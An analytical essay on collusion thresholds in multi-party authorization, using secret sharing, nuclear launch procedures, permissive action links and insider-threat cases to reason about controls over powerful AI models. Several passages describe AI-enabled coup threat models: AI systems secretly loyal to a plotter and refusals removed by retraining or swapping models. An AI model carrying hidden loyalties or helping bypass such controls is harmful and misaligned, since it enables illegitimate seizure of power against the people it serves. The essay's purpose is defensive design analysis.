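# Collusion thresholds in multi-party authorization for powerful AI actions

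## What an approval threshold counts

Multi-party authorization requires more than one person to approve an action. The requirement can be enforced by a procedure, such as a bank's policy that no manager may open the vault alone, or by a machine, such as a computer that will not use a cryptographic key until several people have inserted their cards. Organizations adopt such rules for actions that one dishonest or mistaken person could turn into a disaster, such as launching a nuclear missile, using the key at the root of the internet's naming system, or copying or altering a powerful AI model. A safeguard's collusion threshold is the number of people who must conspire to defeat it.

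The number of people who must collude is often smaller than the number of approvals the rule requires. If a vault takes two managers to open, one dishonest person can still rob it if that person commands both managers, can reset their credentials, or can rewrite the rule. This gap matters most when whoever is seeking the approvals is a usurper, meaning a person or small group trying to seize or keep power illegitimately, from inside or outside the organization.

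### Why usurpers have needed other people

Seizing a state has always required soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and engineers to keep systems running, and any of them may refuse. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the point that even dictators rely on a broad workforce, and that this reliance spreads power through a society.

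The helpers need not be a majority. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. A plotter with perhaps a tenth of the army can storm the main buildings, take the radio stations and announce that the senior generals have joined. Units that prefer the old government then do nothing, because none of them knows that the others feel the same. In one tactic from Singh's book, the plotter gathers the top commanders and tells them that they have all agreed to the coup, and none of them objects.

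Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove even this smaller need for cooperation. Such systems would surpass top human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could run robots in place of soldiers. A leader could have them trained to obey him openly, or someone at an AI developer could plant a secret loyalty in them. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% stayed inactive in a constitutional crisis. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the models they use internally, describes a similar scenario within a company, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model and begin to use it for their own ends. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about too few "fingers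 on the button" in the military, where a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials will not necessarily obey a usurper, though. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's model Claude should behave, makes the same historical argument and concludes that Claude should regard itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required. Claude should refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If training achieves this, AI systems will preserve some of the check that human refusal provided.

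An AI workforce can still refuse to take part in a plot, but this check is more brittle than it is with people. A plotter has to persuade a thousand soldiers one at a time, whereas retraining a model can change a thousand copies together. A plotter might also turn to a different model. Anthropic says on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that it has some specialized models that don't fully fit the document. The refusals of an AI workforce are therefore about as reliable as the controls on who may alter or replace the model.

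Multi-party authorization puts some people back at that point. Forethought proposes that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should take effect only after several people approve them, with more approvers for larger changes of objective. It also suggests multi-party permissions for access to models without safety guardrails, and sign-off from several people before a model helps with research that someone could misuse. This restores only a few approvers where a coup once needed battalions. But an approval rule has one advantage over an army, because a frightened or undecided approver who does nothing withholds approval. In Singh's account, a unit that stays in barracks helps the plotter, since it has in effect let the coup happen.

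### Keyholders, quorums and routes

An m-of-n approval rule lets any m of n named people authorize an action together. Under a company's 3-of-5 rule, for example, any three of five named employees can authorize a copy of the weights of its best AI model (the learned numbers that make up the model; whoever holds them can run and alter it). Each of the five is a keyholder, a person whose approval, key, code or credential counts towards the required number. A quorum is a set of keyholders large enough to authorize the action, and the five employees can form ten different quorums of three. The nominal count is the number of approvals the written rule requires, here three.

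A route is any way to get the action done, whether through the normal approval, an emergency procedure, a credential reset, or a change to the rule. The effective count is the smallest number of people who decide independently that a usurper must win over by any route. People who would follow the same superior count as one. If one administrator at the company can issue replacement cards without a check, the effective count is one, because that administrator can print all three cards.

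Suppose instead that the administrator lacks this power, and the five keyholders are the head of security, two engineers on her team, a scientist and a lawyer. If both engineers would approve whatever she asked for, she can deliver three approvals and the effective count is still one. If only one engineer would, the count is two. It reaches the nominal three only when all five decide independently. These counts stay the same if the usurper is already a keyholder, but he has one fewer person to recruit because he supplies one of the approvals himself.

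Machines can enforce such a rule by mathematics, as Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed. He began from a textbook puzzle: eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. For a 2-of-n rule, take a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and give each keyholder one other point on it. Two points fix the line and therefore the secret. One point is compatible with every possible crossing, so it reveals nothing. A 3-of-n rule uses a parabola in the same way, and an m-of-n rule a polynomial of degree m − 1. (The real scheme does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, which makes all values of the secret equally likely to someone with too few points.)

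Shamir's example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Any three executives insert their cards, and a device rebuilds the signing key, signs the check and destroys the key. A dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices. In a variant for companies with a hierarchy, the president's card holds three points, a vice-president's two and an ordinary executive's one. The device still requires three points, but the president can sign alone, so the nominal threshold of three is, by design, an effective threshold of one. Someone could also bypass the threshold by altering the device to keep the rebuilt key. After the next honest check, that person could sign for the company without an accomplice among the executives.

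### Approving and blocking

In an m-of-n rule, m approvals authorize the action and n − m + 1 refusals block it, since that many refusals leave only m − 1 keyholders who could approve. Blocking an action takes three refusals under a 3-of-5 rule, four under a 2-of-5 rule, and one under a 5-of-5 rule.

Raising m therefore makes misuse harder but paralysis more likely. Shamir warned that giving each member a veto can halt a group's work, and recommended choosing m and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop it. *Distributed Protocols*, a set of university notes on cryptography, explains that when the threshold is close to n, an adversary who wants only to obstruct needs to corrupt very few people. To ensure that m − 1 corrupt keyholders can neither act nor obstruct, the other n − m + 1 must be able to form a quorum without them. This requires n to be at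 least 2m − 1, so a majority of the keyholders must be honest. The 3-of-5 rule meets this condition exactly.

A usurper can also benefit from blocking an action. If the rule governs a protective action, such as shutting down a compromised model or revoking a stolen credential, a high threshold helps him by making the action easier to block. An organization may therefore want to require five approvals to release a model but only one to stop it.

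### The chance that a corruptible quorum exists

Suppose that each of n keyholders is corruptible with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least m of them are corruptible is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = m, m + 1, …, n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p = 5%, the chance that both keyholders under a 2-of-2 rule are corruptible is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the chance that none of the five is corruptible is 77.4% and the chance that exactly one is corruptible is 20.4%, which leaves about 2.3% for two or more. Requiring a third approval from the same five people lowers the chance that enough of them are corruptible to about 0.12%.

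The table also shows the opposite risk, that too few keyholders will approve an action the organization legitimately needs, assuming each keyholder is independently absent or unwilling 5% of the time in such cases.

| Rule | Refusals that block | Chance of a corruptible quorum | Chance that a legitimate action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
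| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 10 | 8 | 1.2% | under 0.0001% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A 2-of-2 rule is about nine times safer from misuse than a 2-of-5 rule, although a usurper must recruit two people in both cases. A 3-of-10 rule is also less safe than 2-of-2, despite requiring an extra approval. The threshold m is the number of people a usurper must recruit, who can be any of the n keyholders. Organizations tend to add keyholders so that someone is always available, but each addition gives a usurper another person to approach.

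The value of that choice depends on what the recruiter knows. The formula gives the chance that a corruptible quorum exists on the list, which is his chance of success only if he can tell who belongs to it. If he picks m names blindly and the first honest person he approaches reports him, his chance is pᵐ whatever the size of n, which is 0.25% for any rule with m = 2. Real recruiters fall somewhere between these cases, and the people around them do not reliably raise the alarm. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Supervisors or coworkers had already noticed worrying behavior in 97% of them, but the organizations had ignored the signs.

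A larger staff can still be useful. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts Scott Sagan's point that hiring more guards at a nuclear plant raises the chance that one of them works for the attackers. He replies that a very small force may be unable to apply a two-person rule, under which no one may be alone with, or act alone on, a sensitive system, while a larger force can. He notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. In terms of the formula, a larger n can make a larger m possible, and the harm comes from raising n without raising m.

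The 5% is only illustrative. Nobody has measured what share of keyholders of a given kind would help a usurper, and p surely changes with the request, since a person who would leak a file for money might refuse to help with a coup. Designers still have to pick a number, and the designers of the internet's root key worked to a target of one in a million.

### Winning a key without winning its holder

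A recruited keyholder knows what the usurper wants and agrees to help, and p describes only this case. A usurper can also deceive a keyholder into approving something that looks routine, coerce one with threats, or replace one who refuses. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, for example, opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, as Bunn and Sagan recount, thieves dressed as policemen came to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage, and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. The thieves met the two-manager requirement even though neither manager was dishonest. Background checks may catch corruptible keyholders, but they do not protect an honest one whose family is in danger. A keyholder also needs a source of information that the requester does not control, to guard against deception, and a post from which the requester cannot remove him,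 to guard against replacement.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula's result depends mostly on the keyholders being independent. If two keyholders are always alike, both corruptible or neither, the chance that both are corruptible under a 2-of-2 rule is the full 5%, twenty times the figure in the table. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the chance, from 0.25% to 0.73%. Such correlations come from sharing a superior, an employer or a grievance. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards killed her together, months after she had ordered a military operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of the crimes, yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey rated such a group a highly credible threat. A share of recorded crimes can't be used to estimate p, but it does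 show that insiders conspire with each other.

Keyholders can also weaken one another without any ill will. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's hypotheses about adding guards to a security system, including "social shirking", in which each guard relies on the others to be watchful. Similarly, an approver who signs because a colleague has already signed adds a signature without making a separate decision. It is unclear how strong this effect is. In one of Sagan's models, each extra guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and the force becomes useless at six guards. Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, and the collapse disappeared. He found no public data that could settle which model is right.

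The formula also assumes that the normal approval process is the only route. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI models, notes that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls. Where one executive can do that, the effective count is one, however many keyholders the normal procedure involves. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that some would be hard to remove without a fight and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when they face no obstacles. The second point is a reasonable guess about motives, but safeguards that rely on it would not protect against a patient leader.

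Finally, the formula assumes a fixed list of keyholders, but real lists change as people leave, fall ill or lose their posts. Shamir saw it as an advantage of his scheme that a company could add or delete shares as executives came and went, without affecting the other shares. But someone has to decide who gets the new shares. If that person can fill m places with loyalists, the original keyholders' character and the designers' careful choice of m and n no longer matter.

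## Minuteman launch crews: two keys in each of two control centers

The U.S. Air Force keeps its Minuteman III nuclear missiles in uncrewed silos. Two officers in an underground launch control center several miles away control ten missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert*. Five centers make up a squadron, and any of the five crews can send commands to all 50 of the squadron's missiles. A launch normally takes two crews, so it nominally requires four officers.

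The officers work under the two-person rule, which the Air Force uses to guard against mistakes and unauthorized acts by someone working alone (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Requiring a second crew in another control center guards against the same risks from a single crew acting alone.

### From the order to the launch vote

The older Minuteman II system enforced the rule by placing the two key switches 12 feet apart, so that neither officer could turn both. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes how an alarm sounded and a coded message came over the loudspeakers. The two officers checked that the message was genuine, opened a small red safe, took a launch key each and strapped themselves into their chairs. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* adds that the commander called out the code letter by letter and the deputy repeated it. The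 officers then turned their keys together.

In the 1990s the Air Force installed a new console at which the officers sit side by side, and its designers had to replace the 12 feet with something else. The exact procedure is classified. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a history website's reconstruction from unclassified material, gives roughly this sequence:

1. The order appears on the console. The officers compare the authentication codes in it with codes from a safe that has two locks. If they match, the order came from higher authority.
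2. The officers enter an unlock code that arrived with the order. The console generates six letters and shows three to each officer, who must type them in correctly before time runs out. The missile is now enabled, meaning that it will accept a launch command.
3. The commander operates the launch switch, with the key, and one other switch. The deputy operates two more. All four switches must turn within two seconds of each other, which takes four hands.
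4. The console sends one launch vote to the missile.

In Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, an officer who manages the codes compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol. Launching it takes two votes, from two separate crews.

### A second vote, a veto or silence

After one crew votes to launch, a vote from any of the other four crews in the squadron starts the countdown. Any crew can instead send an inhibit command. According to Nuclear Companion, this returns the missile to its locked state after five minutes unless another launch vote arrives. The officers in Wiese's article confirm that several centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. One loyal crew can therefore stop one rogue crew, but not a launch that several others support.

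If no other center responds, a timer runs out and the lone vote takes effect. This provision is meant for use after an attack has destroyed the squadron's other four centers. Nuclear Companion does not give the timer's length, and a reader who evidently knew the equipment objected that the procedure for a sole surviving crew is more complicated than a timer. If the account is broadly right, two officers can launch when the other eight are dead, cut off or willing to do nothing. A rogue crew would then benefit from the others' inaction, as the plotters did in Singh's account of coups.

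Missiles can also take launch commands from an airborne command post. The crews must answer a prompt from their equipment every six hours. If they fail to do so within ten minutes, the missiles become ready to accept a command from the aircraft, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. The aircraft must still send a valid code to launch them. A retired Air Force pilot said on Twitter that no such aircraft is routinely in the air to respond, and that any other control center can answer the prompt. In the older system, the aircraft could supply the second vote, and an officer in Wiese's article says that it could launch the missiles even if someone had compromised every crew on the ground. None of these accounts gives the number of people aboard who must act together.

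### Four officers in two pairs

A rogue launch needs both officers from each of two crews. A squadron has ten officers on duty at a time, in five crews, so only ten different quorums are possible, compared with 210 if any four officers could authorize a launch. If each officer had a 5% chance of being corruptible, as assumed earlier, the chance that a given shift contained a corruptible quorum would be about 0.006%, compared with about 0.10% under the any-four rule. Grouping the keyholders in fixed pairs therefore makes a corruptible quorum about 17 times less likely, without raising the number of people a usurper has to recruit.

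Crew rotation offsets part of this gain. If pairings are random and change with every 24-hour shift, nine squadrons make about 3,300 draws a year, and a corruptible quorum would be on duty somewhere in the force about once in five years. Its members would still have to know about one another, but plotters who did could wait for the roster to assign them to the right posts together.

The count of four also assumes that each deputy decides independently of their commander. According to Wiese, crew commanders train their deputies on the job. A young officer may well follow the lead of the person who taught them. If both deputies would follow their commanders, the effective count is two.

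All four officers also answer to the same squadron commander, but this probably does not reduce the count of independent parties to one, as a shared superior normally would. The crews learn to act on a coded message regardless of the sender's rank, and a squadron commander who telephoned two centers and told them to launch would have no valid code to give them. Authentication protects the officers' independence from every superior except those who can issue an authentic order.

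The officers in Wiese's article explain the two-crew design as a balance between "positive control", the ability to launch whenever the president orders it, and "nuclear surety", the ability to prevent a launch at any other time. The second vote supports surety, and the override supports control. The officers give no calculation showing that two crews are better than three.

Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, recounts that crews had always slept on duty in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. In the 1970s the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, decided to let one officer nap during a shift so that it could save money by employing fewer crews. To compensate, in 1977 it removed the missiles' enabling code from the control centers. A crew now receives that code only with a launch order, so four willing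 officers can no longer launch a missile on their own.

Violations continued after crews were permitted to sleep. The Air Force twice punished officers for opening a control center's blast door while one of the two was asleep, according to Fox News' *Key findings in AP nuclear missile corps probe*. The officer who is awake still can't cast a launch vote alone, because the switches need four hands, but he is alone with the equipment, which the two-person rule was supposed to prevent.

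### Screening the keyholders

Every missile crew member must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), the military's system for selecting and monitoring people who work with nuclear weapons. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), the current manual, classes missile crew posts as "critical", the more demanding of its two categories. Before certifying a candidate, an official considers a background investigation, medical and personnel records, a personal interview and a drug test. Once certified, military members take a drug test every year and must report any conduct, their own or a colleague's, that may affect reliability.

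An officer can start work on an interim certification while the background investigation is still open, but the manual forbids pairing two such officers. This keeps the two people the Air Force knows least about from forming a team.

The manual calls the program "the commander's program" and makes the commander solely accountable for judging who is fit for duty. Only the certifying official can suspend someone, and permanent removal also needs a reviewing official's approval. So the chain of command that gives the crews their orders also decides who sits at the consoles.

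The program has produced something rare in this field, a measured rate at which trusted people turn out to be unreliable. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled Defense Department figures for all the services from 1975 to 1990. A selection of years shows the trend:

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
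| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals over the whole period, and alcohol abuse for 11%. The rest came from mental or character traits (20%), courts-martial and similar misconduct (16%), poor attitude (15%) and negligence (8%). Abrams attributes the fall in the 1980s mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

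The program is now much smaller. It covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016, including 5,919 in the Air Force, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Another 36,464 Air Force security personnel were in a separate program. Abrams's percentages combine guards, technicians and launch officers, so they do not apply directly to today's smaller group.

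Suppose, though, that 3% of launch officers are unreliable, each independently of the others. The chance that four particular officers are all unreliable is then less than one in a million, but this estimate depends on two weak assumptions.

One is that decertification measures willingness to help someone seize power. Most of the people in the table lost their certification for drugs, drink, temperament or indiscipline, and few of them would have helped a usurper. A disciplined, sober officer who believed in the usurper's cause would pass every test. The figures also count only the people the program caught. Two submarine crew members from the Bangor base in Washington State committed murders within seven months of each other in 1989 and 1990. Both were certified as fire-control technicians, who help carry out launch orders. One of them was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun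 and claim to be a trained assassin, but according to Abrams, none of this had reached his superiors.

The other weak assumption is that people become unreliable independently of one another. Unreliable people can be concentrated in one unit, and their superior may have a reason not to look for them. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) describes an Army missile battalion in which four marijuana dealers identified 125 other members of the unit as users. Twenty-three of those involved were in the reliability program and stayed in it because investigators lacked hard evidence against them. At another Army missile site, a company commander ignored a request for drug detection for three months because he knew replacements would be hard to find.

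### Half the launch officers at one base

The best-documented case of such clustering among launch officers came to light in January 2014 at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Officers there had shared answers to monthly exams on emergency war orders, the messages that direct the targeting and launching of missiles. The cheating ran from November 2011 to November 2013, according to *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014). Investigators identified 100 crew members as possibly involved and cleared nine. The remaining 91 were almost half of Malmstrom's launch officers, who numbered roughly 190 at the time, according to *Cheating at Malmstrom* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014).

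The main investigation substantiated misconduct by 79 officers. Of these, 71 had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers but received none, and five had known about the cheating but not reported it, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. Four junior officers, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", were central to the exchange. They sent answers by text message, and one message included a photograph of a classified test answer. Three of the four were also suspected of illegal drug activity.

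The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident, when agents on a drug inquiry found test material on officers' phones. Lowther (2015), who served on the investigating team, writes in *A year later* that nobody cheated in order to pass. The officers wanted scores of 100%, because promotion depended on perfection and anything less could bring punishment. Investigators concluded that leaders had pressed for high scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The Air Force fired nine commanders, and the head of the wing resigned.

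The chance that four randomly chosen Malmstrom officers were all implicated was about 5%, compared with less than one in a million under the independent 3% rate. Sharing exam answers when half of one's colleagues do so is very different from launching a nuclear weapon, so 48% is not an estimate of the share of officers a usurper could recruit. But a quorum comes from a single squadron, and Malmstrom shows how far one unit's standards can drift. Investigators who interviewed officers at the other two missile bases found no sign of cheating there.

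Malmstrom also bears on the risk that an honest colleague will report a recruiter. Officers there sent incriminating messages to dozens of colleagues over two years, and no colleague's report ended the scheme. Some officers outside the scheme may never have heard of it. Those inside had learned which colleagues kept quiet, something a plotter would otherwise have to take some risk to find out. The four librarians trusted one another with classified material, and two launch votes also require four officers, although nothing suggests that the librarians ever thought of misusing a missile.

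### When the president gives the order

The two-crew rule protects against a launch that nobody in authority has ordered, but not against one ordered by a president. The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and military advisers must transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president does not need the agreement of the military advisers or Congress, according to an earlier edition, *Defense Primer* (2020). The service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the command system likewise describes that system as supporting the president's authority over nuclear use.

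To order a launch, the president calls the Pentagon's command center, reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", and specifies an attack option (Gronlund, 2018). The code proves who is calling, and the launch crews then make a similar check. The message they receive contains plan and target numbers, timing and codes, none of which would help them tell retaliation for an attack from a strike meant to keep a president in power. They are underground, with minutes to act, and have no independent source of information about what has happened.

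If the usurper is the president, the nominal count is therefore one. The crews add to the effective count only if enough of them would refuse an authentic order. But according to Wiese, the Air Force's reliability program is meant to weed out people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered, as well as people who might launch without an order. This screening makes the four officers a better safeguard against a rogue crew but a worse one against a rogue president.

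The voting rule also makes refusal ineffective unless it is widespread. Two votes out of five are enough to launch, so at least four of a squadron's five crews must withhold theirs to prevent a launch. One officer's refusal can stop a crew from voting, so four officers in four different centers could in principle hold back the squadron's 50 missiles. If a lone vote takes effect after a delay, the fifth crew must also refuse, or some crew must inhibit the launch.

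If each officer independently has an even chance of refusing, and those who refuse only leave their switches alone, a crew votes to launch 25% of the time, and at least two of a squadron's five crews do so 37% of the time. If the president orders all nine squadrons to fire, the chance that none does is under 2%. If only one officer in ten would refuse, each squadron has a more than 99% chance of launching. These figures leave out the lone-vote provision and the airborne command post, which both make a launch more likely, and inhibit commands, which help those refusing until other crews override the commands.

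Maintenance workers have a stronger veto, at least in principle. Each silo has a switch that isolates the missile from outside launch signals. Once a worker has turned it, the launch crew can monitor the missile but cannot fire it. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that maintenance crews needed no more than two days to switch off 450 missiles in 1991, when the president ordered them off alert. Because a launch takes minutes, workers could block a president's launch order only if they reached the silos before the order did, and they would have to act against their own chain of command.

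A different approach is to require approval before the order reaches the military. Gronlund and her colleagues have proposed requiring two officials in the line of presidential succession to approve any nuclear attack order. This would raise the nominal count from one to three, and unlike the launch crews, the approvers could ask why the president wanted to attack. The increase in the effective count would depend on which officials had to approve. The president cannot dismiss the vice president or the speaker of the House, but can dismiss the cabinet secretaries who are also in the line of succession. If both approvers were secretaries, the president could fire them for refusing and ask their replacements.

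## Permissive action links: a code held away from the weapon

A Minuteman crew cannot launch without a code that arrives with the order. A permissive action link (PAL) applies the same idea to the nuclear weapon itself, using a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming the weapon without a code held elsewhere. The people who guard or carry the weapon do not need to know the code in peacetime. If they turn against their government or someone takes the weapon from them, another person still holds the code.

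### Inside the lock

The principle behind PALs is public, though the detailed designs are secret. A PAL is a switch in the weapon's arming circuit that closes only when it receives the right code. In a prototype from the early 1960s, the switch and its decoder sat deep inside the weapon, and a cable connected them to a socket that a crew could reach. Anyone who wanted to wire around the switch had to take the weapon apart first.

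Early codes had four digits, and later ones had six and then twelve, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. A short code gives little protection by itself, because someone who tried a new code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in 28 hours. Later PALs therefore limit the number of wrong tries. After too many, the weapon permanently disables itself (Bellovin, 2004, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*). If the limit were five tries, a thief would have one chance in 2,000 of guessing a four-digit code and one in 200,000 of guessing a six-digit one.

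Designers also had to stop a thief from bypassing the lock. Anderson's chapter describes mechanisms that deform the plutonium core or blow up essential parts when someone tampers with the weapon, which must then go back to the factory to be rebuilt. The designers assumed that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked.

Published assessments of how well this works differ. The chapter quotes one that says even a thief with drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) more cautiously describes PALs as devices that "delay" unauthorized people. Bellovin thinks a skilled attacker could have bypassed the early models but probably not the newest. Some weapons also lack the automatic self-damage, according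 to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the department's public handbook.

### Weapons on allied runways

By the early 1960s the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe. American inspectors found a German or Turkish aircraft on a runway, carrying live nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot took off, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb. The pilot could take off without anyone's approval, and the sentry could stop him only by force.

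President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons on June 6, 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) came with five options from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest option, at about $23 million, which also covered weapons that American forces held in Europe and on carriers in European waters.

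Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve:

- stop a deranged individual;
- satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control;
- stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or a battle;
- make weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them.

He expected the available locks to help against the individual and the troops. He thought only a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with could fully defeat a group that had seized it.

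Historians disagree about which danger mattered most. Bellovin calls distrust of allies the original motivation. Anderson's chapter argues that the government sold the policy to Congress as protection from foreigners, although a rogue American officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. But Wiesner arranged his list by technical difficulty, so its sequence does not show his priorities. Three of his five options covered only weapons assigned to allied forces, which supports Bellovin's view. The chapter also misdates the order, placing it after the Cuban missile crisis, which began four months later.

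American generals resented the suggestion that their troops might be untrustworthy, and feared that a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. According to Bellovin, they accepted the locks because locked weapons could go closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the program ahead of other work. Wiesner had estimated that installation would finish in August 1964, but ten years after that date some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock, and the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over them. In 1981 half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

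### What the code adds to the count

Suppose that two custodians guard a weapon under the two-person rule. Without a PAL, a usurper who wins over both can use it. With a PAL, he also needs someone who can supply the code. If h people each know the code, and every person involved is independently corruptible with probability p, the chance that he can get both the weapon and the code is:

P = p² · (1 − (1 − p)ʰ)

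The table uses the same illustrative 5% as before.

| Who can supply the code | Nominal count | Chance that a usurper can get weapon and code |
|---|---|---|
| No code needed | 2 | 0.25% |
| One distant officer | 3 | 0.013% |
| Any of five distant officers | 3 | 0.057% |
| Any of 20 distant officers | 3 | 0.16% |
| Any of 20 distant posts, each with two officers who must agree | 4 | 0.012% |
| The two custodians themselves | 2 | 0.25% |

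A single distant codeholder makes misuse 20 times less likely. If 20 officers know the code, the usurper still has to recruit three people, but most of the benefit is lost. Requiring two officers to agree at each of the 20 posts restores it.

The real system is not based on any published calculation of this kind. The Department of Defense handbook sets numerical limits for accidental detonation but none for deliberate misuse. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per serious accident.

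How PAL codes are held is only partly public. Wiesner noted that commanders could keep the combination at any level, and that even the American officer guarding the weapon could hold it, in which case the lock does not increase the number of people who must collude. Bellovin reports that air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form, so a colluding group there would need someone who can decrypt them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes a system in which crews must enter two different codes at about the same time, so that no one person can arm a weapon. Such codes must stay split even after casualties, and Anderson warns that a commander's death should not leave his deputy holding both halves.

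Maintenance offers another route to unauthorized access, because technicians must use a separate code to disable a weapon's tamper protection before servicing it. If every weapon shared one code, a technician who learned it while changing a battery could unlock them all. Designers therefore built the system so that a central office can work out each weapon's code from a universal code, but nobody can work out the universal code from a weapon's code.

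A PAL adds someone from higher in the same chain of command. Bellovin quotes a general who worried that his superior at Strategic Air Command, Thomas Power, was unstable and could launch the force under certain conditions. If someone above Power had held the code, he would have had to win over one more person. If his own headquarters had held it, he might still have been able to launch alone. Because a PAL adds no one outside the chain of command, it cannot restrain a president, who has sole authority to order its release.

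The Soviet Union used people from different hierarchies instead. It declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971 and, according to Bellovin, relied on the military, the KGB and a political officer. A rogue commander could not order the other two to agree, although the Communist Party's leaders had authority over all three.

### The eight zeros

The locks on Minuteman missiles did not increase the number of people who would have to collude in an unauthorized launch. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the locks to eight zeros. When he was a launch officer in the early 1970s, the checklist told crews to make sure that nobody had dialed in any other digit. The command worried less about an unauthorized launch than that a lock might delay a wartime order. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had insisted on the locks,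 learned of the zeros from Blair about four decades later and was outraged.

The military has denied the story, telling Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair answered with the Air Force's own manuals. In the edition in force in 1973, the eight dials on the launch-enable panel stay at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has a crew member turn a switch without entering a code. The 1978 edition adds a step in which the crew dials in an unlock code.

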